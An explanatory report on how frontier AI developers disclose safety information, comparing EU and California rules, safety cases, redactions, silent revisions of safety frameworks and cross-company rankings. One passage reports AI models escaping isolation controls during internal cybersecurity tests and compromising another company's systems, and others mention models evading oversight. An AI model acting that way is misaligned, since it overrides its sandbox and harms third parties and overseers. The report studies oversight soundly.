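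Most companies describe the security of their model weights by listing controls. OpenAI's framework lists encryption, approval by several people, logging and outside assessments, among others. It does not specify which attackers these controls should stop, so a reader can't tell whether the controls are enough. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires companies to set a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers. It also defines one kind of attacker as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals, with several months, up to €1 million and existing equipment for cyberattacks, but no prior access to the company. A company that claims to be secure against such a group can test the claim by hiring one to attack it, then report how far the group got.

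The report should state which models staff use internally, for what work, with what access to the company's systems, and how the safeguards differ from those on the public version. Internal use can put other companies at risk. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, OpenAI now treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and public release, with its own tests and monitoring.

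An incident entry needs dates, the harm, the cause and the fix. The report should also include near misses, and say if there were none, because readers otherwise can't distinguish a quiet year from a missing section. The number of incidents alone is a bad measure of safety, since a company that improves its monitoring will find more of them. It is more useful to check whether the same cause appears twice.

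The report should name the person or body that approved the release, at least by role, and state what advice they received. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A checkable report would state what the group recommended for each release and whether leadership followed that advice. STREAM adds two good questions that few companies would volunteer to answer: how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed about them.

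Finally, the report needs a dated list of changes since the last one, with the reason for each change. A reader who has to find them by comparing two long documents line by line will miss some of them.

### What the EU and California require

The EU's Model Report covers most of these items, but California's transparency report, defined in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, covers far fewer. The table lists the duties of large developers, which in California go beyond the basic facts that every frontier developer must publish.

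| Item | EU Model Report | California transparency report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk threshold | A detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, with safety margins | A summary of the risk assessments; the thresholds are in the safety framework |
| Test and elicitation | Tasks, scoring, elicitation and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs per relevant test | Not named |
| Result and uncertainty | All relevant results, with human scores where applicable; no express demand for margins of error | A summary of results; uncertainty not named |
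| Mitigations | All of them, with their limitations and why they are robust enough | Only as part of "other steps taken" under the framework |
| Weight security | The attackers to be stopped, the measures taken and how they meet the goal | Not named; practices are in the framework |
| Internal use | How the company uses the model, including to develop, oversee or test other models | Not named; separate summaries go to the state |
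| Incidents | Separate reports, though an incident can force an update | Not named; separate notices go to the state |
| Who decided | How the company decided and whether outsiders had a say; no names | Not named |
| Changes | A changelog with reasons, a version number and a date at each update | Not named |

Even five random samples are valuable because they show the AI Office what the model actually wrote, which no summary can replace. Random selection matters because a company that chooses its own examples will choose flattering ones. None of the three reports in the study by Reed and colleagues contained a sample question. The AI Office can also ask for more samples.

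The EU's list omits margins of error, which is a mild weakness. The code requires tests of "high scientific and technical rigour" and mentions statistical significance as one way to demonstrate it. A company could meet this requirement in its internal work and still send the AI Office a percentage without a margin of error. Smaller companies may also reduce the level of detail throughout the report.

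The EU also requires forecasts, but in the safety framework rather than the Model Report. For each risk with defined tiers (levels of danger), a company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and must explain its assumptions. An official can later compare the forecast with what happened, so it is one of the easiest items in the code to check. If a company forecast in 2026 that it would not reach the next tier before 2029, and reached it in 2027, its other judgements about risk deserve less trust. In the Model Report, the company looks only six months ahead, describing in general terms how it plans to develop the model further and what new safeguards it intends to add.

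California's law does not require forecasts or specify what the separate summaries of risk from internal use must contain. A large developer must at least describe in its published framework how it manages this risk, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The summaries sent to the state on how companies applied that approach could still range from one page to twenty, depending on how careful each company is.

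California and the EU also differ in how much they ask companies to report after an incident. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists four items for a notice to California: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use. The European Commission asks for the chain of events, the harm, the company's response, a root cause analysis, and any related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses. According to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*, California must begin publishing yearly anonymised incident reports by January 2027. If companies also published their own incident counts, readers could compare the totals.

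California nearly required companies to disclose more. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes committee amendments that would have required transparency reports to include capability thresholds, state when a model exceeded them, and describe the measures taken in response. Developers would also have had to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control. The final section requires summaries instead, and only encourages companies to match or exceed industry best practice.

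In practice, the stricter list may determine what both reports contain. OpenAI's framework treats the Model Report and the transparency report as the same document, and the company publishes details of its assessments in system cards. An official drafting requirements from scratch could copy the EU's list and add margins of error, a count of incidents and the role of the person who approved the release.

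### Safety cases

A company can answer all nine items honestly and still not show that its model is safe, because the list doesn't require it to connect its answers. Suppose a company reports that its safeguards against biological misuse did extremely well in tests, and admits in its security section that a well-funded criminal group could steal the weights. Thieves could strip the safeguards from a stolen copy, so the test results don't show that the model poses little risk.

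A safety case does. It is a structured argument from evidence to the conclusion that a system is safe enough, and industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use it. For the invented company it might look like this:

- Conclusion: Model X will not give an amateur significant help in making a biological weapon.
  - The public version refuses dangerous requests. Evidence: the September attack test.
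  - Staff quickly block users who get past the refusals. Evidence: a drill with planted offenders.
  - Nobody outside the company can get a copy without safeguards. Evidence: an attempted theft by hired experts.

All three supporting claims have to hold. The admission about criminals defeats the third, and the conclusion goes with it.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes a safety case from a safety framework. The framework covers how a whole organisation manages risk, while a safety case covers one system and can explain how the company followed its framework for that system. Writing out the safety case's argument also helps the developer and outsiders find its weak points.

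In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

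The Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, described how the process works:

1. The training team writes a case covering how it trains the model to behave well, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
2. A colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the case and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
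4. Internal oversight bodies can see the case, and auditors get enough access to verify it.
5. If someone finds a new problem that could undermine the case, such as a security flaw, the company must immediately start its plan for pausing the affected runs.

According to 卜, OpenAI was already putting these guidelines into practice. The dissenting report is the most promising part, because people who have spent months on a model are badly placed to see the flaws in their argument for it. But the dissenter works for the same company. The guidelines also concern training, so they don't by themselves give the public anything to read when a model is released.

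Safety cases, like other free-text reports, are hard to compare across companies, and a skilled writer can make a thin case look convincing. A list of required items is easier to compare and harder to embellish, but it doesn't explain how the items bear on the overall risk. It therefore makes sense to require both, with the items as evidence and a short case explaining why they add up to an acceptable risk. The EU partly does this by requiring companies to justify in their Model Reports why the risks are acceptable and to state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail.

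### What a company may withhold

Some of this information would be dangerous or costly to publish. For example, a list of the biological questions that a model answered well could help an attacker. Details of elicitation techniques may be commercially valuable, because the techniques that draw out dangerous abilities also draw out useful ones.

California lets companies redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A company must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting, and must keep the full text for five years. This invented note would satisfy the duty to describe and justify: "We removed two paragraphs that name the biological agents in our test, to protect public safety. The scores are unaffected."

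Under the EU code, the AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except those required by national security law. Any public summary may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the safeguards. The code doesn't expressly require the company to tell the public what it removed.

STREAM suggests that a company can make redacted text more credible by giving the sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and printing that body's statement in the public report. For elicitation, Reed and colleagues suggest that the third party publicly confirm that the testers followed best practice. They also point out that many details need only light editing. For example, a company can publish a sample question with the pathogen's name removed, and a single question reveals little of the benchmark.

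Combining these ideas gives three versions of one report. A reasonable division would be:

| Item | Public | Regulator | Auditor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological test | Score, margin of error, expert score, one edited question | All questions, random sample answers, elicitation details | Raw logs |
| Weight security | Type of attacker the company defends against, result of an outside test | Controls and known weaknesses | Access records and test findings |
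| Internal use | Number of models and general purpose | Abilities, access and safeguards of each | Usage records |
| Incidents | Number, severity and repeated causes | Full chain of events | Internal incident log |

The public version of a report has to agree with the regulator's version. Each sentence in the public version should summarise something in the regulator's, so that an official can compare the two and see whether the company has softened a finding.

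Critics can fairly object that redaction will leave little of substance in the reports. The company decides what counts as a trade secret, and almost anything about training a frontier model might qualify. California requires the company to keep an unredacted copy for five years but not to hand it over routinely, so the full text could go unread for that whole time. The duty to explain a redaction is also weak, because the concern that justifies the redaction can justify a vague explanation too.

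Many of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found in company reports had nothing to do with secrecy, since companies could have filled them by copying a few facts from a benchmark's published paper, such as the number of questions or the scores of human experts. Of the three unmet requirements that the study discusses in detail, only two, sample questions and elicitation, raise any worry about security or trade secrets. The third, stating what evidence would have changed the company's mind, gives an attacker little help.

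A company has to explain a redaction but not an omission. The report California requires doesn't have to mention elicitation, so a company that leaves it out doesn't have to explain why. This distinction can confuse readers. OpenAI's public framework, for example, gives no dates for reaching higher risk tiers and no tiers for harmful manipulation, one of four risks for which the EU code requires tiers. OpenAI describes its approach to that risk as exploratory. The fuller version that goes to the AI Office may contain both the dates and the tiers, but outsiders can't tell whether it does.

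A longer list of required contents would help readers more than tighter rules on redaction. Once a rule names an item, a company that leaves it blank has to give a reason. The rule can also name facts that a company may never redact, such as how many tests it ran, whether outsiders took part, who approved the release and which sections it cut from the report.

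## Tracking how commitments change between reports

A company can meet all its safety commitments by weakening the ones it would otherwise break. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher) reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. A later model scored 49%, just within the limit. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found that in June 2026 xAI replaced the limit with a general statement about acceptable risk and published no account of the change. As a result, a MASK score alone is no longer enough to show that xAI broke its own rule.

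An analyst who checks xAI's next report against its current framework will not see the old limit. To judge progress, the analyst has to compare the company's promises from one report to the next, as well as examine its conduct.

### How to compare two versions

Zhu's method works for any framework with at least two versions:

1. Save a dated copy of every version, along with the company's other safety documents.
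2. Split the older version into single commitments. Each is a statement that the company will, intends to or may do something.
3. Find the counterpart of each commitment in the newer version. Match by subject, since the wording and section numbers may differ.
4. Mark each commitment as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document or added.
5. Read only the company's own account of the revision, and ask whether it would tell a reader that this commitment changed, and in which direction.

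Saving copies matters because companies sometimes replace a file without changing its version number. Zhu found nine such replacements. Most made no substantive change, but in March 2025 Meta deleted a few words from its framework's scope, so the framework no longer covered models that only match the best existing ones. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Readers will need a copy of the old text to see what the rewrite removes.

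In step 4, Zhu counts a new wording only if it is a material change, meaning that it changes what the commitment binds the company to do. Zhu checks whether the revision changed what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who acts, how firm it is, what the company discloses or what follows from a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is also material, because the company had promised to cover every item on the list, but dropping an item introduced by "for example" is not. If a commitment becomes stricter in one respect and looser in another, Zhu counts it as weakened.

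These real cases from Zhu's study show the range of results:

| Company | Earlier commitment | Later version | Company's account | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Not to release a high-risk model | Release it if mitigations lower the risk enough | Changelog gives the old and new rule | Weakened, announced |
| Microsoft | Discuss improving the framework every six months | At least every twelve months | Changelog mentions "adjusting" the schedule | Weakened, partly announced |
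| Google DeepMind | A threshold for models that can speed up AI development, or have done so, with doubling as an example | Only models that have done so, with no figure | Announcement describes the definitions as "sharpened" | Weakened, partly announced |
| OpenAI | Continue to enable outside research and government access for testing | Outside evaluation at the company's discretion | No mention in a changelog of twelve items | Weakened, silent |
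| Anthropic | Plan independent audits of security | A more general statement in a separate compliance document | No mention | Moved, silent |

### The silent revision rate

Zhu turns the last step into a measure called the silent revision rate, the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. A change is announced if a reader of the account would learn what changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not what happened to it. It is silent if the account doesn't mention even the group. The rate comes in two forms:

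- Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Suppose a company makes 20 material changes to its framework, and its changelog fully announces 7, partly announces 7 and omits 6. The strict rate counts partly announced changes as unannounced, which gives (6 + 7) ÷ 20, or 65%. The lenient rate counts only the omitted changes, which gives 6 ÷ 20, or 30%. When a change is partly announced, readers know where to look but still have to compare the two versions of the framework.

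Twenty changes are too few to reveal much about the company's habits. Zhu uses the Wilson score interval, a standard margin of error for percentages from small samples. For a rate *p* among *n* changes, its two ends are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.65 and *n* = 20, the interval is (0.746 ± 0.230) ÷ 1.192, or about 43% to 82%. The interval for the lenient rate is about 15% to 52%.

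The 65% is exact for this one revision. The interval matters when someone uses that figure to judge how the company usually behaves. The formula treats the 20 changes as independent, but one person may have written the whole changelog, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

A company that publishes no account has no rate, even though its readers are the worst off. An official who used the rate as a target would have to count a missing account as 100%, because otherwise a company could avoid a bad score by publishing nothing.

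### What Zhu found

Zhu collected every available public version of the frameworks from the twelve developers that have published one. Seven of them had issued at least two labelled versions. Zhu traced 710 commitment instances across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Four of those pairs are from xAI, which never published an account of its revisions, so the silent revision rates are based on the other eight pairs, from six companies.

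Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes. The companies announced 140 of them, partly announced 134 and did not announce 118. The rate of unannounced changes is 64% (interval 59% to 69%) under the strict measure, which includes partly announced changes, and 30% (interval 26% to 35%) under the lenient measure, which excludes them.

| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
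| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | Itemised | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | Itemised | 21 | 86% | 62% |
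| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Across all twelve pairs, Zhu counted 306 changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them, or 75%, the company weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's revision. Including them lowers the share to a little under half. Because the companies added new commitments while loosening existing ones, the 75% doesn't show that frameworks as a whole became weaker.

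Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. Under the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). Weakenings were silent at a higher rate in seven of the eight revisions, though some of these contained only a handful of strengthenings. In its two accounts, Google DeepMind fully announced 11 of 17 strengthenings and none of 23 weakenings.

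Under the lenient standard, the gap nearly disappears (33% against 30%). Companies mentioned the general area of a change about as often for weakenings as for strengthenings, but they were less likely to make the direction clear when a commitment had been weakened. This does not show that companies hide weakenings. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, and the staff who write changelogs may be keener to describe new work.

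Companies did announce some of the best-known weakenings of their commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It listed this change in its changelog, and Fortune (2025) reported that the revision as a whole split safety experts. The same revision also weakened the commitment on outside research and government access, but the changelog did not disclose this.

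Anthropic loosened its pause commitment in two stages. According to GovAI, the original policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate mitigations in place in time. Zhu found that the October 2024 version replaced a broad form of this promise with one to act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime, and that the changelog didn't mention the change. A narrower promise to pause training remained until version 3.0 in February 2026, when Anthropic explained at length why it was dropping such commitments.

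### How far to trust the numbers

Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. A Claude model did the first pass and three repeat runs, and fresh instances of it coded the disputed cases again without seeing the earlier answers. Two other Claude models then checked a sample of 50. Zhu settled the disagreements but had also written the coding rules and the hypothesis. Models from one family may misread texts in the same ways, and Anthropic, which makes these models, is one of the companies in the study. A second human team could check the coding, since Zhu has published the texts, the rules and every coding decision.

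The models agreed well on whether a change was material and on its direction, but less on whether the company had announced it. On that question, the two checking models scored about 0.6 against Zhu's codes on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of these disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partly announced.

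When Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, mainly because Zhu recoded silent changes as partly announced. The strict rate is therefore less sensitive to how disputed cases are coded. On the sample of 50, the strict rate was 58% under Zhu's codes and 52% and 55% under the checking models' codes.

Whether a change weakens a commitment can depend on small details of wording, as with Google DeepMind's threshold. Zhu describes the change as the removal of a number, but the earlier text gave doubling only as an example, and under Zhu's own rules dropping an example is immaterial. The change still counts as a weakening, but only because the new threshold excludes models that could speed up AI development but have not yet done so.

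The rate also depends on how finely the analyst splits the commitments. If a company loosens its testing rules in one sentence that covers three kinds of test, an analyst could count one silent change or three. Zhu also counted by section of the document, treating a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it. This lowered the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Anyone comparing two companies should therefore split both frameworks by the same rule. No similar count exists for other industries, so nobody knows whether 64% is unusually high.

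Weakening a commitment may also be a sensible correction. Stelling and colleagues, who scored frameworks at one point in time but saw two companies revise theirs during the work, point out that a company may have learned that its original commitment was badly calibrated, or may even have tightened its internal practice while simplifying the public text. According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, said the old version created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting to them would have forced a very costly slowdown. If that is right, companies could test more honestly under a looser commitment. Readers can weigh such an argument only if they know that the commitment changed.

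### Marked-up texts, changelogs and the 30-day duty

The most complete account of a revision is a redline, a copy of the new text with every addition and deletion marked. Anthropic publishes redlines for most revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and no other developer in Zhu's study did. In April 2026 Anthropic described version 3.1 as two minor clarifications plus small edits for style and clarity. Zhu traced all 61 commitments in that revision and found five material changes, four of which weakened commitments. The redline marked all five, but the two written summaries included only three. Neither summary mentioned a change to the rule on when a Risk Report covers an internal model.

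A redline doesn't separate important edits from trivial ones or show whether a commitment became stronger or weaker. Anthropic's redline for version 3.1 had 15 edited passages, six of them purely editorial. Redlines help least when a company rewrites the whole document, because nearly every line is then marked. Anthropic's rewrite for version 3.0 was the only revision since May 2025 that it published without a redline.

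An itemised changelog is easier to read, and a narrative post can better explain the company's reasoning. In Zhu's study, the strict rate, which is the share of changes left unannounced or only partly announced, was 61% for itemised accounts and 70% for narrative ones. With eight revisions, that difference could easily be chance. Length made little difference. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and had a rate of 67%, while Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 took 358 words and had a rate of 48%. Rates tended to be lower where companies listed more separate items, though Microsoft listed six and fully announced only 3 of 21 changes.

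California's SB 53 asks for something different. When a large developer makes a material modification to its framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, as Mayer Brown summarise the duty. The law doesn't define "material modification", and a justification gives the reason for a change without necessarily listing what changed. Suppose a company downgrades its promise of outside testing from "will" to "may". It could publish this invented justification:

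> We have updated our testing provisions to reflect the limited supply of qualified outside evaluators.

A reader would learn that something about testing had changed, but not that the company may now skip outside tests altogether. An entry that listed the change would be hardly any longer:

> Section 4.2, outside testing before release: "will" is now "may". This is weaker. Reason: we could not find enough qualified evaluators.

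The EU code goes further and requires a changelog of how and why the framework changed. But a company could describe the "how" in general terms, as Microsoft did with its schedule. Zhu found no sign that the legal duties have made companies more open so far. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to draw conclusions about the law's effect.

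Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. The list should come with a redline, since a company that decides which changes are material can leave one out. The company should also keep every old version online. Anthropic's separate compliance framework has an itemised changelog covering four versions, but the company had withdrawn the first three by the time Zhu collected the documents. In one entry, Anthropic records that it revised its risk tiers in all four categories, but outsiders cannot tell whether the tiers became stricter without the earlier text.

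None of this stops a company from weakening its commitments, as long as it discloses the change. In May 2025 Anthropic announced what it called a minor revision to a footnote on security. Its standard for protecting model weights had excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state, but the new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard. Outsiders could criticise the decision because Anthropic had described the change exactly.

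A law could forbid companies from weakening their commitments, but they would then have reason to promise less from the start. Gallagher describes Anthropic's legally binding compliance framework as much thinner than its voluntary policy.

Progress reports are a natural place to record these changes. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to its policy since the previous report, including its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The company also archives former safety goals, with their original wording and target dates, in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. One goal, set in February 2026 with a target date of 1 January 2027, was to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards, one that at least matched the efforts of everyone in its public bug bounty programme. Anthropic recorded the goal as completed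 on 6 October 2026. Because the original wording is still available, readers can check whether the company lowered the target in the meantime.

### Outside monitors

Several outside groups now watch for changes that companies don't announce. The Midas Project, a nonprofit critical of the industry, runs a public log called Watchtower that records edits to AI companies' safety policies and cases where it believes a company broke them. ConductAtlas (2026), an automated service, saves copies of company web pages and compares them sentence by sentence. Such software catches every edit, including trivial ones, and in May 2026 ConductAtlas logged that OpenAI had removed a few words from the header of its business terms. People still have to decide which edits matter, and Zhu notes that Watchtower has no formal measure or test of how reliably its staff do this.

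A monitor can also compare the current text with what the company does. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project alleged in September 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times. In a framework published that May, OpenAI had promised to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. Its reports on three later releases contained no tiers and used its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says does not assess loss of control. OpenAI replied that it was confident it complied with the law, and that the newer framework explains how its practices fit specific regulations. A company with two overlapping frameworks can thus leave readers unsure which promises apply, even if it has changed neither.

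Outside monitors can see only public texts, and they can compare versions only if they saved the old one before it was replaced. The EU's AI Office doesn't have this problem, because signatories of the code must send it every update of their frameworks. It could already calculate the silent revision rate for every signatory and ask a company why a commitment disappeared.

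## Comparing reports from different companies

An official has to compare two companies' reports to learn which one handles a risk better. The first round of the G7 scheme is the best test of such comparisons so far, because every company received the same 39 questions. However, the companies interpreted the questions so differently that outsiders could compare few of the answers.

### The first round of G7 reports

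*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, September 2025) examined the first 20 reports for the OECD. The OECD's summary of the results, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, notes that the larger technology firms tended to focus on risks to society as a whole, while other organisations assessed particular applications. Firms that sell to consumers published documents about their models, but suppliers to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts, so a supplier that discloses little in its report may have told its customers a great deal. The OECD acknowledged that reports were sometimes hard to compare because participants ranged from frontier developers to small teams working on regional language models.

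Bogen and colleagues, from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, published a more critical study in January 2026. They read 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed the scheme, worked for AI companies or represented civil society. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the answers may not reflect what the wider AI community thinks. Their counts from the reports are more reliable because anyone can repeat them.

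Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of specific models, and one wrote mainly about specific models. Eight wrote as developers and six as deployers, while the other ten mixed the two or did something else. Suppose a cloud provider writes that it tests all its products before release, and a start-up describes three weeks of tests on one model. The start-up gives more detail, but readers can't tell whether it treats its other models the same way, or whether the cloud provider's tests are any good.

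A report's length is a poor guide to its content. The second-longest report, at 43 pages, came from TELUS Digital, which marked several sections "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. Software firms whose customers supply the data also found the questions on training data largely irrelevant. Counting blank answers as missing safeguards would be unfair to these companies.

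About a third of the reports linked heavily to outside pages. Some companies used the links to add detail, while others used them instead of answering. Companies can revise the linked pages without announcing it, which makes these reports hard to compare with the next year's. Bogen and colleagues found that the developers under the most public scrutiny sometimes gave the least detail and pointed to their own policy documents, even though they could have given the most.

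The reports were hard to compare partly because many of the questions covered whether an organisation does something, but not how. On privacy, for example, companies answered that they had policies but said little about how they keep personal details out of training data. Most reports also did not distinguish existing practices from plans and pilots, and few included figures such as error rates.

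Companies also wrote for different readers. *Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency* draws on University of Tokyo researchers' interviews with 11 of the first 19 participants and identifies five audiences: international bodies, governments, business partners, the general public and the company's own staff. A report written to reassure customers will probably leave out much of what a regulator wants to know.

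Google, Microsoft and Amazon all filed reports and donate to Brookings, and one of the study's authors had joined Amazon's cloud business by the time it was published. The study criticizes large developers, so these ties probably did not soften it much.

### What version 2.0 fixes

The 2026 version of the questionnaire addresses two of these faults. Its separate questions for each role should lead to fewer "not applicable" answers, and its tick-boxes make practices easier to count.

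The OECD's findings on AI agents illustrate the limits of such counts. OECD staff found that 16 of the 26 organisations that build or deploy agents describe how they cover agents when managing risk over a system's lifetime. Eight assess the whole system around the model, including the tools it can use and the data it can reach. One of these eight is a micro-enterprise, which counts as much in the total as a frontier developer would. The totals show how common a practice is, but readers still need the free text to judge who does it well.

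None of the updates that the OECD (2026) listed at launch addresses who the reports are for, whether they should describe one model or the whole company, or the use of figures on results. The new form also changes the questions, which makes a company's 2026 report harder to compare with its 2025 report.

### Why figures can mislead

A score depends on how the testers obtained it, so two companies' scores on the same test may not be comparable. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each task in a test of hacking skill on each try. With one try per task, it scores about 20%. If the testers allow five tries and count a task as solved when any try succeeds, it scores about 67%, because the chance of failing five independent tries is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

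Repeated tries at the same task are rarely independent. A model that always solves one task in five and never solves the others scores 20% however many tries it gets. If every try at every task had an independent 20% chance of success, the model would score 67% on the best of five. A model that averages 20% on single tries can therefore score anywhere from 20% to 67% on the best of five, so readers can't calculate one score from the other.

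The invented scores below all come from a model with the same underlying ability, assuming independent tries.

| How the testers run and score the test | Score |
| --- | --- |
| One try per task | 20% |
| Five tries; any success counts | 67% |
| Five tries; at least three must succeed | 6% |
| One try, with safeguards that refuse half the tasks | 10% |
| One try, after the model has memorised the answers to a quarter of the tasks | 40% |

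The 67% figure is the best guide to the danger from an attacker who can try again, since that attacker needs only one success. The 6% figure is more useful for judging whether the model could carry out a long attack unattended, where each step has to work reliably. Both figures are valid, but a report that gives either one without the method is nearly useless for comparison.

A model that has memorised test answers can score higher without being more capable. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the 13 companies it assessed had adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with their tests. Readers therefore can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorisation.

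Two companies may use different tests for the same danger. A score of 70% on one company's private biology questions and 55% on another's doesn't show which model is more capable in biology, because one set of questions may be harder. Even if both companies use the same test, one may have tested its released model and the other an early version that it then trained for another month.

Companies also choose which results to publish. Suppose a company gives a model ten equally hard tests of 100 questions each, and the model has a 50% chance on every question. By luck alone, the lowest of the ten scores will typically be about 42%. A company that publishes only that result makes its model look less dangerous without writing anything false. Readers need a list of every test the company ran to detect this.

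### How outsiders turn reports into rankings

Several groups outside the industry read company documents and turn them into scores.

In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues gave 13 companies one point for each of 100 facts they disclosed. Of these facts, 34 concern what went into a company's main model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern how people use it. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six themselves. The average score was just under 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

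The average had been 58 in 2024, but the two years are not directly comparable because the researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added companies. Mistral AI lost 37 points, some of them possibly because it did not submit a report after doing so in 2024. Some companies did become less open. Meta submitted reports in both years and still lost 29 points, and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the computing power and energy it used for training.

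The index's main weakness for anyone interested in safety is that it weights all 100 indicators equally. A company gets one point for disclosing its risk thresholds and one for disclosing how much water it used in training. Only ten indicators fall under the headings of risks and mitigations, so a company could score 90 while disclosing nothing under either. An official could compare companies on those ten indicators instead of the total score.

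The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) attempts to grade safety itself. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the index's fourth edition in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, using public documents, news reports, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. Not every expert graded every area. Each company's overall score is the average of its grades in the six areas, with an A counting as 4.0 and an F as 0.

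Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta scored 1.32, followed by the Chinese developers Z.ai with 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud with 0.87. xAI scored 0.65, DeepSeek scored 0.47, and Mistral AI came last with 0.33. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety.

Small differences in these scores mean very little. If five experts graded an area and one of them raised a company's grade from D to D+, its overall score would rise by 0.01, which is the entire gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed.

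The grades also depend partly on whether a company cooperates with the institute and agrees with certain policies. One indicator is whether the company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it would be safe. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it did not return the survey, and the published grades don't show how much the missing response contributed to the drop. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* points out that the scores do not certify that any model performs safely in use.

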